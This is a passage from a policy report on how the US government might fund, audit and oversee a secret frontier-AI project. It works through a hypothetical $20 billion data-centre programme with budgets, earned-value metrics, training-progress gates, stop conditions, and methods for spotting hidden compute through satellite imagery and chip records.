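The NRO and the Energy Department each had a large unspent balance that officials wanted to use for something new. But the Energy Department had to request the transfer in a published budget, and the appropriators could refuse it.

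Other parts of the mission are harder to track. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. Pledged computing time may be worth much less than its list price, so an overseer should not treat the sum of the two figures as a budget. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

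The full cost is also unclear, because Gil calls Genesis a decade-long endeavor and the request covers one year. The House committee supported the mission but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to a summary by the scientific society AGU (2026).

Some of the projects concern national security, and the executive order requires the mission's computing platform to follow classification rules where they apply. The totals for awards and funding do not separate classified work from open work, so outsiders cannot calculate the classified share. A classified project could grow inside Genesis without changing the published totals much. But the mission as announced is a program of research grants and shared computing, not a hidden effort to build a frontier model.

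### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at all mental work. It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defense orders. The recommendation did not include a cost estimate, specify how much of the work should be secret, or set out how the spending would be checked.

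The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to who would pay for a secret AI project. It spent about $2 billion, and wartime officials hid the money in Army accounts and told only a handful of congressional leaders what it was for.

Harris and Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, went into much more detail in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the government could run a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI far more capable than people at all tasks. They concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee it, because it has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure and security. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Private laboratories would develop the AI, while the department supervised at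 a high level and closely monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

Under the plan, investors would pay for making the AI more capable and would receive profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which Harris and Harris think investors have too little reason to fund. They also suggest tax breaks if the project needs more private money. If several laboratories merged into the project, they could share the profits according to each company's market value. Harris and Harris warn, however, that this might let the largest companies capture their regulator.

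For the government's share, they recommend "no-year" money, which never expires. They say that a project like this must not have its funding frozen every time Congress is late with a budget, which is roughly Genesis's position now. They also admit that Congress would give up some of its power over the project, and the history of the NRO's reserves makes this a serious objection. Ordinary research money has a time limit, so an old uncommitted balance eventually becomes a legal problem that an auditor can spot, but no-year money can sit in an account indefinitely without breaking any rule.

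Harris and Harris call for checks like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology alone. They also want officials to be able to talk directly to researchers, including whistleblowers, because some laboratories reportedly filter what they tell the government. Either measure would help uncover bad news. But they also list freedom of information requests as one way sensitive details of a data center could leak, and The Intercept needed such a request to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts.

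The government could disclose more of the project's spending if less of the project had to be secret. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes sealed buildings, computers cut off from outside networks and background checks that can take years. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models, told the publication that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Most laboratory staff do not need to read a frontier model's full weights, which are the numbers that make it work and that a thief would want to copy. If he is right, the government could protect the weights without classifying the price of the buildings, electricity and chips. A rival might still learn something from those figures, so officials would probably resist publishing them in detail.

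The administration's most recent step is a policy task force, though it is easy to mistake for a secret project. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead this "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, religious organizations and consumers. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, which also explains the phrase in the Energy Department's announcements. He did not announce a budget for the task force or a model for it to build.

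### AI in the latest budget requests

Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies gave a single public figure for AI in their main fiscal 2027 requests. The two published intelligence totals do not show AI separately, and the closest lines elsewhere cover more than AI:

| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | What the line covers |
|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Technology and Autonomy | $102.5 billion | A section of the Pentagon's $350 billion request for mandatory funds |
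| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Mainly drones and other autonomous systems |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | $1.2 billion | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission |

The first figure comes from the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The autonomous warfare group had $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so the request would multiply its budget by about 240. The two Pentagon lines may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the request also had a category for "presidential priorities", which combined AI and data infrastructure with missile defense, drones and the defense industry.

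Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the autonomous warfare group's funding was to come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that is separate from annual appropriations and needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A reconciliation law can provide several years' money at once. The 2025 law, for example, gave the agency responsible for nuclear warheads $3.9 billion that it can use through fiscal 2029. An AI project funded this way would not have to return to the appropriators for money every year, which would weaken their leverage over it.

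### Four ways to pay

The proposals and budget requests point to four ways of financing a secret AI project. A hypothetical project, Juniper, plans to spend $20 billion on a data center and a frontier model, but the cost rises to $30 billion. Under direct appropriation, the government reimburses everything. Under a purchase contract, it promises to buy $24 billion of computing and model access over six years. With a loan guarantee, lenders provide $16 billion and investors $4 billion. In the fourth case, investors pay for the whole project and the government spends $3 billion on security and oversight.

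| Method | Government's cost | Who bears the overrun | Where Congress could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | $30 billion | Government | Budget request, classified annex and program cost reports |
| Long-term purchase contract | $24 billion | Company, unless it gets a new price | The contract and notices of cancellation costs |
| Loan guarantee | $11 billion if the company defaults and the government recovers $5 billion | Investors first, then the government | Yearly estimates of the cost of federal credit |
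| Private capital under secrecy rules | $3 billion | Investors, unless the government rescues them | The security budget, but no regular report on the whole project |

Direct appropriation costs taxpayers the most in this example, but it gives Congress the best view of the overrun because someone has to request the extra $10 billion. This check is weaker if the project has no-year money or a large reserve, because managers can then absorb much of the overrun before they ask for more.

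The commission's request for multiyear contracting authority fits the purchase contract. The company borrows against the government's promise, builds the data center and carries the risk of higher costs. Congress may not learn of an overrun while the price stays fixed. When the company can no longer absorb the loss, it will probably ask the government to take over its costs, as the A-12 contractors did. The government also has to keep paying if a better model appears elsewhere, unless it pays to cancel. For large multiyear purchases, the Pentagon must normally tell the defense committees about any cancellation costs that its budget does not cover. For Juniper, the committees would learn more from that notice than from the yearly payment.

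Loan guarantees can make a large commitment look small. The Pentagon already lends through its Office of Strategic Capital, and its proposed increase for that program also depended on reconciliation. Under federal budget rules, Congress provides money for the expected loss on a loan or guarantee, not its full value. If officials think Juniper has a 20 percent chance of defaulting and that a default would cost $11 billion, the calculation, leaving out interest and timing, is:

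Budgeted cost = 0.20 × $11 billion = $2.2 billion

The government has nevertheless guaranteed $16 billion. If Juniper's prospects worsen, officials raise the estimate in a later year, and the law provides the difference without a new vote. A committee should therefore ask for the amount guaranteed and the assumed chance of default. For a classified borrower, it would also have to make sure that the loan was reported separately, not just included in a total for the whole lending program.

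Harris and Harris rely on private capital because it keeps most of the cost off the federal budget. Investors normally watch a company's spending closely, but secrecy could prevent them from learning why the money ran out. Securities law allows an agency head with presidential authority to direct a company to depart from the usual bookkeeping rules for national security reasons. The agency must send the intelligence committees a summary of these directives every October, which might be the only regular notice Congress receives that a company's public accounts are incomplete.

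Investors might not bear the whole overrun, either. The Pentagon deferred the A-12 contractors' debt partly to protect a supplier it needed, and the government would find it even harder to let its only superintelligence project go bankrupt. Harris and Harris want private investment concentrated in a single project, which would make a rescue more likely.

### What the AI bills before Congress would reach

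*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers concern safety, so a regulator could approve a model without knowing whether the project that built it was $10 billion over budget.

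Their effect on a classified project would depend on what triggers each rule:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. An agency that builds a model for its own use may never release it, so it might never need approval.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a company train a model that it later adapts for the Pentagon. To follow the model into a compartment, they would still need someone to read them in.
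- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Its regulator could still block a dangerous model, but would first have to know that the model existed.

All three would probably apply more easily to a private laboratory than to a government one, because their rules are mainly about companies. The final definitions of "developer" and "release", or any exemption for national security, could change that.

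Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A ban that applied to federal agencies could make a secret superintelligence project illegal, but someone with access would still have to find the project.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. If the model were classified, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, as it did against the A-12 contractors. In that case, the Supreme Court let each side keep the money it already had. Someone injured by a secret AI system would usually have received nothing before suing, so the same ruling would leave them without compensation.

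## Applying the checks to a secret AI project

The AI bills before Congress deal with safety, so a committee worried about waste in a secret AI project would have to rely on the checks that officials neglected on the A-12 and the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA). Juniper, the invented $20 billion project, shows how far those checks apply to AI. Suppose Congress pays for it directly over five years, and one contractor builds the data center and trains the model under a cost-plus contract. Juniper's figures are made up, though several are based on published estimates for real data centers.

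| Budget line | $ millions | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11,000 | Chips, servers and networks that draw 500 megawatts |
| Buildings | 5,000 | Land, five data halls and utility connections |
| Power | 600 | Two years of electricity |
| Staff | 1,800 | 600 people for five years, at $600,000 a year each |
| Training runs | 1,600 | Data, testing, and computing rented before the halls open |
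| Total | 20,000 | |

Juniper would be about half the size of the largest known AI data center, an Amazon site in Indiana that draws 1,037 megawatts, according to *Data centers* by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Chips, buildings and power take 83 percent of the money, and auditors can check those costs by ordinary methods without seeing the model. Whether they were worth paying depends on the other 17 percent, which is much harder to judge.

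### Showing the full cost

Officials could easily split Juniper's funding across the budget. An intelligence agency's research account might fund the chips, staff and training runs, while a military construction account funded the buildings and an air base paid the electricity bill. A legislator with access only to the last two would see a $5.6 billion project. To prevent this, someone on each committee that votes on part of Juniper should have a single page listing every account and the $20 billion total.

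Even the $20 billion covers only the first five years. Chips age quickly, and financial analysts criticized companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If the government ran the center for ten years, it would probably have to buy a second set. That would add $11 billion at the original price, and eight more years of electricity would add $2.4 billion, bringing the total to about $33 billion, excluding any further salaries.

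An outsider can check the electricity figure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a data center outside the biggest cloud companies needs 1.4 times the power its computers draw at peak, mostly because of cooling. Juniper would therefore need a 700-megawatt connection. At 70 percent average use and an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be about $300 million a year.

### Tracing the money and the computing time

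By the end of the second year, Juniper's accounts might look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | Appropriated | Obligated | Paid | Not committed | Committed but unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,500 | 8,800 | 4,400 | 700 | 4,400 |
| Buildings | 4,600 | 4,400 | 3,600 | 200 | 800 |
| Staff, power and training runs | 1,900 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 700 | 0 |
| Total | 16,000 | 14,400 | 9,200 | 1,600 | 5,200 |

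The unspent balance is $6.8 billion, or 17 months of spending if Juniper now pays out $400 million a month. Half of the unpaid chip money is for the fourth hall, which the contractor hasn't finished. Chips lose more of their usefulness in storage than satellite parts do, because they need replacing sooner. The committee should ask whether the supplier can deliver later or provide a newer model.

Juniper's managers allocate time on the chips as well as money. At the ratio Epoch AI gives for similar sites, Juniper's five halls would hold about 600,000 H100-equivalents, a common measure of computing power based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Three halls running for a year would supply about 3.15 billion chip-hours. If managers lend a tenth of that to another secret program, no money moves between accounts, and the usual limits on transferring appropriations may not cover the loan.

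The loan's dollar value depends on the accounting method. Spreading the purchase price of the chips over five years values it at $132 million. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those rates the loan is worth $536 million or $741 million, although newer chips may do the same work for less. Juniper's overseers should therefore keep a second ledger in chip-hours, showing how many went to the main training run, experiments and other programs, and how many went unused.

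### Testing the bid

An independent team could estimate most of Juniper's cost without access to the compartment that holds the AI model. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utilities. Juniper is half a gigawatt, so its estimated cost is $13 billion for the servers and networks and $6 billion for the rest.

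| $ millions | Contractor's bid | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| Buildings | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Power | 600 | 600 |
| Staff | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Training runs | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 24,000 |

Three quarters of the gap is in chips and buildings. The contractor may have an honest explanation, since Epoch AI warns that real costs vary a lot with the hardware, the negotiated price and the local labor market. A supplier's signed quote for $11 billion would settle the matter, but the government learned from FIA that a company's claim to be more efficient is not enough.

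The price of rented computing can change quickly. If the contractor had planned to rent 400 million chip-hours while it waited for the halls, they would have cost $680 million at the October 2025 price and $940 million five months later. It might also have found nothing to rent, because SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. Purchase costs seem steadier. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time.

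The contract could account for the swings by tying the rental price to a public index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly price measures for three Nvidia chips, drawn from cloud companies, marketplaces and surveys of contract prices. An index would let the committee distinguish a market increase from an overrun that the contractor caused.

The rest of the training estimate depends on judgment. The independent team has allowed for failed runs that the bidder left out, and only people who have trained large models can tell whether that allowance is prudent or excessive. Most of them work for companies that might bid. The government would have to borrow a few, give them security clearances, and bar them from working on a competing bid, so the team would be small.

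The Young panel advised budgeting satellite programs at 80 percent confidence and holding at least a fifth of that budget in reserve. For Juniper, that could mean a budget of $30 billion, with $24 billion for planned work and $6 billion in reserve. But the panel could base its confidence levels on decades of satellite programs. An estimator can compare Juniper's halls with dozens of data centers, but has almost no finished government projects to compare with its training runs.

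### Measuring construction

Earned value suits the buildings well, because each hall has a budget of $1 billion and is plainly finished or unfinished. After two years the plan called for four halls. The contractor has finished three and spent $3.6 billion on them:

Cost index = 3,000 ÷ 3,600 = 0.83

Schedule index = 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75

Forecast = 5,000 ÷ 0.83 = about $6,000 million

The forecast matches the independent estimate, which suggests the bid was too low from the start. The contract can assign credit for a half-built hall based on events an inspector can see, such as the roof going on, the transformers arriving and the cooling equipment passing its tests.

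These events can also be used to check the contractor's claims. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report in which satellite data pointed to delays that the companies denied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not match the images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so their cost is not a good reason to skip this check.

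A delay may have nothing to do with bad management. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because power and grid equipment are in short supply. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. An overseer should compare Juniper's schedule index with those of open projects before blaming the contractor.

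### What would count as progress in training

The A-12's contract specified what the finished aircraft had to do. Juniper's contract might promise a model that is "the best in the world" at some kind of analysis, but that standard will have changed while the building is still under construction. Because the final product isn't fixed, the two sides have to agree on what the contractor earns as the work proceeds.

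Suppose that at the end of the third year the contractor has spent half of the $1,600 million for training runs. Four plausible measures give very different pictures:

| Measure | State of the work | Earned value ($ millions) | Cost index | Forecast ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Half of the planned chip-hours | 800 | 1.00 | 1,600 |
| Tasks completed | 72 of 120 experiments and engineering jobs | 960 | 1.20 | 1,333 |
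| Test score | Up from 30 to 72, with a target of 90 | 1,120 | 1.40 | 1,143 |
| Gates passed | One gate passed, worth a quarter of the budget | 400 | 0.50 | 3,200 |

The amount of computing used is the worst of the four measures of progress because it tracks only spending. A failed training run uses as many chip-hours as a successful one, so the cost index will stay near 1.00 whether or not the runs succeed, as long as chip-hours cost what the plan assumed.

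Counting tasks rewards the contractor for doing the easy ones first. It also encourages managers to pass milestones while postponing the work, as the A-12's managers did with design reviews. Juniper could finish 119 of its 120 tasks and still lack a working model if the last task is the full training run.

A test score comes closer to what the government wants, but some points are harder to earn than others. The table treats a rise from 30 to 72 as 70 percent of the way to the goal, although the last 18 points might take more computing than all the earlier ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores rose predictably as models improved. They did on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse in larger models.

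Lourie and colleagues also found that how researchers set up a test can change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose steadily with scale in one group's experiments but went up and down in those of another group, which had formatted the task differently and offered a different number of answer choices. In another comparison, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured the models' general progress on computer code instead of web text. A contractor that chooses its own test can therefore report a flattering trend without falsifying any results.

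Newer forecasting methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's future scores from its scores so far and its errors on individual pieces of text. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard formula, and it worked on families of models it had not been trained on. Both papers used openly available models, many of them tiny by the standards of a project like Juniper, so neither shows how predictable a full-scale secret run would be. To use the newer method, the government would need the contractor's intermediate results, so the contract has to entitle the government to them.

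A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that it did not train on, does improve reliably with more computing and data. A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model, so the most defensible scheme combines loss with tests that the contractor has never seen. Juniper could start with a small training run, then do a medium run using a tenth of the full computing, and then the full run. Before each run, the contractor and the independent team would each file a forecast of the loss and the test scores, with a margin of error. The contractor would pass the gate if the results fell within both margins or beat them. Requiring two forecasts stops the contractor from setting itself an easy target.

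In the table, Juniper has passed its small-run gate and failed the medium one. The $3,200 million forecast is probably too high, because partial success at a gate counts for nothing and passing the next gate could halve the forecast. The figure should be investigated before it goes into the budget.

Someone trustworthy also has to write the hidden tests. The government finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its August 1, 2026 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, since a contractor could otherwise train its model on them. But if the method is also secret, outside scientists can't point out its flaws before a committee relies on it.

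### When to stop

The cost-growth law for major intelligence programs offers a starting point, though it might not cover Juniper if the Pentagon ran it as a weapons program. If the baseline is the contractor's bid, the two alarms come at $23 billion and $25 billion, and the independent estimate of $24 billion already exceeds the first before work begins. If the baseline is the independent estimate, the alarms come at $27.6 billion and $30 billion, and the second comes just as the reserve runs out.

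A cost limit would not catch a model that stays within budget but performs poorly, so Juniper needs two more conditions. First, the contractor should not start the full training run until the medium one has passed its gate. Second, the independent team should run the best commercial models through Juniper's hidden tests every six months. If one of them performs well enough, the project should stop spending until a named official explains to the committees why the government still needs its own model. The Senate intelligence committee fought for years over a similar question about the stealth satellite.

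When a condition suspends the project, the officials deciding its future should ignore money already spent. Suppose Juniper has spent $15 billion by the end of the third year and needs another $9 billion to finish. Ending the contracts would cost $1 billion. Another agency would take over the chips and halls, which are worth $6 billion now and would be worth $3 billion if Juniper kept them until it finished.

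Cost of continuing = 9 − 1 + (6 − 3) = $11 billion

The government should continue only if it expects the finished model to be worth more than that. Chips have an active market, so Juniper's equipment would be easier to sell than the A-12's tools and parts, which had little value to anyone else. But security rules might force the government to keep or destroy some of Juniper's equipment.

### The double black box

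Few officials could apply these tests with confidence. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues in Just Security that national security is already a "black box" because classification hides decisions from the public, congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and the courts usually defer to the executive. AI is a black box too, because even its programmers generally can't follow how a system reaches an answer. When an agency uses AI in secret, outsiders can't check its decisions, and the officials making them don't fully understand them. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book in which Deeks develops this argument.

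Deeks is mainly concerned with whether the government acts lawfully and can justify what it does, for example when software picks out possible targets in drone footage. Her argument applies to only some of the spending. Counting chips doesn't require understanding the neural network that runs on them, so secrecy is the only black box around most of Juniper's budget. The second black box, the opacity of the model itself, matters for the training runs. Nobody can look inside a half-trained model and tell whether it will be good, whereas an engineer can see what is missing from a half-built wing.

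Deeks's most useful remedy for Juniper is a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent technical staff. She also proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute, and regular reports to Congress. The reports would be less useful if no one receiving them could understand a training forecast. She adds that foreign allies, technology companies, and states and localities can act as checks because the federal government needs things from them. A data center, for example, depends heavily on the county where it is located.

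### What secrecy cannot hide

Juniper would require land, a 700-megawatt power supply, rows of backup generators and enough cooling equipment to be visible from orbit. Epoch AI finds data centers by looking for these features in satellite images, then estimates their computing power from the size and number of the cooling units. It also reads air quality permits, which data centers normally need because diesel generators pollute. The applications often give the number of buildings and the owner's name. Less of this information might be public for a site on a military base.

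The method works without the owner's help, even in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It projected that the site's power would roughly double by early 2028. Outsiders can also track growth in scope. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) lists Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 319 megawatts and projects that it will reach at least 1,360.

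The $6.4 billion figure is essentially the site's estimated power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard price, so it would be the same even if Huawei had paid twice the going rate. Outside estimates can therefore show how big a secret project is and roughly what it ought to cost, but not whether the contractor overcharged.

The estimates are also fairly loose. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Juniper's 500 megawatts, that means a range of 357 to 700 megawatts, and a cost for chips and buildings of $14 billion to $27 billion. A committee could use such an estimate to show that officials were wrong to say the project cost $5 billion, but not to detect a 20 percent overrun. The analysts sometimes make bigger mistakes. They first put Microsoft's Wisconsin site at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building, because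 they had misidentified its cooling system.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. It cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The paper could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $380 million to $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. A secret project as large as the Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 combined might therefore go unnoticed, while one the size of Juniper would be hard to hide.

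Chip orders also leave evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programs probably bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they think about a million would remain unexplained after a fuller search. Juniper would need more than half of those unexplained chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that suppliers of other specialized parts may have useful records too, but concedes that a well-guarded underwater site would be hard to find by any of these methods. A site could also stay off the public grid by using a military reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some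 aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

The simplest way to hide Juniper would be to rent space in a publicly known data center. Epoch AI says it often cannot tell who is using a site, or how much of it, because the rental deals are secret. Its database covers 96 sites and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even a public map of all those sites would not show a citizen which halls the government was paying for, but a cleared auditor could tell from the leases.

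### How heavy the checks should be

People who want to move quickly will object that these checks would slow Juniper down while a rival country races ahead. Their best precedent is the F-117, which six Air Force officers were enough to monitor. If the whole center sat idle at a gate for two weeks while testers reviewed the medium run, the government would lose two weeks' use of its most expensive asset. But a failed full run might waste 90 days, so the pause saves time on average if it has more than a 14 in 90 chance, or about 16 percent, of preventing that failure. If the chips do other useful work during the review, a much smaller chance is enough.

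Fear of espionage is a better argument against some checks than others. Each additional person who can see the training methods is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit. But a construction auditor needs to see only the invoices and the building site, not the model. Only the people who review the training forecasts and run the hidden tests, perhaps 20 in all, need access to the core of the project. At Juniper's salaries they would cost $12 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the budget over five years.

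Private financing would justify dropping the construction audits at most. Taxpayers have less reason to care about an overrun that someone else covers, but the rest of the policing shouldn't be left to investors, because secrecy and the prospect of a government rescue would both weaken their oversight.

The main reason for strong checks is that the government would have few alternatives. Perhaps a handful of companies could train Juniper's model, and after the award only the winner would know how the work was going. On the A-12, the Pentagon analyst Gary Christle could contradict the contractors because he could compare their aircraft with a long record of others. Juniper's overseers would have a much shorter record and would depend more on what the company chose to measure.

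The contract should therefore strictly limit who sees the data, but give the 20 reviewers every forecast, every intermediate result and the chip-hour ledger, in the form the contractor's own engineers use. The reviewers should have access from the day the government signs, so that nobody can dismiss them as latecomers, as officials did with Christle.
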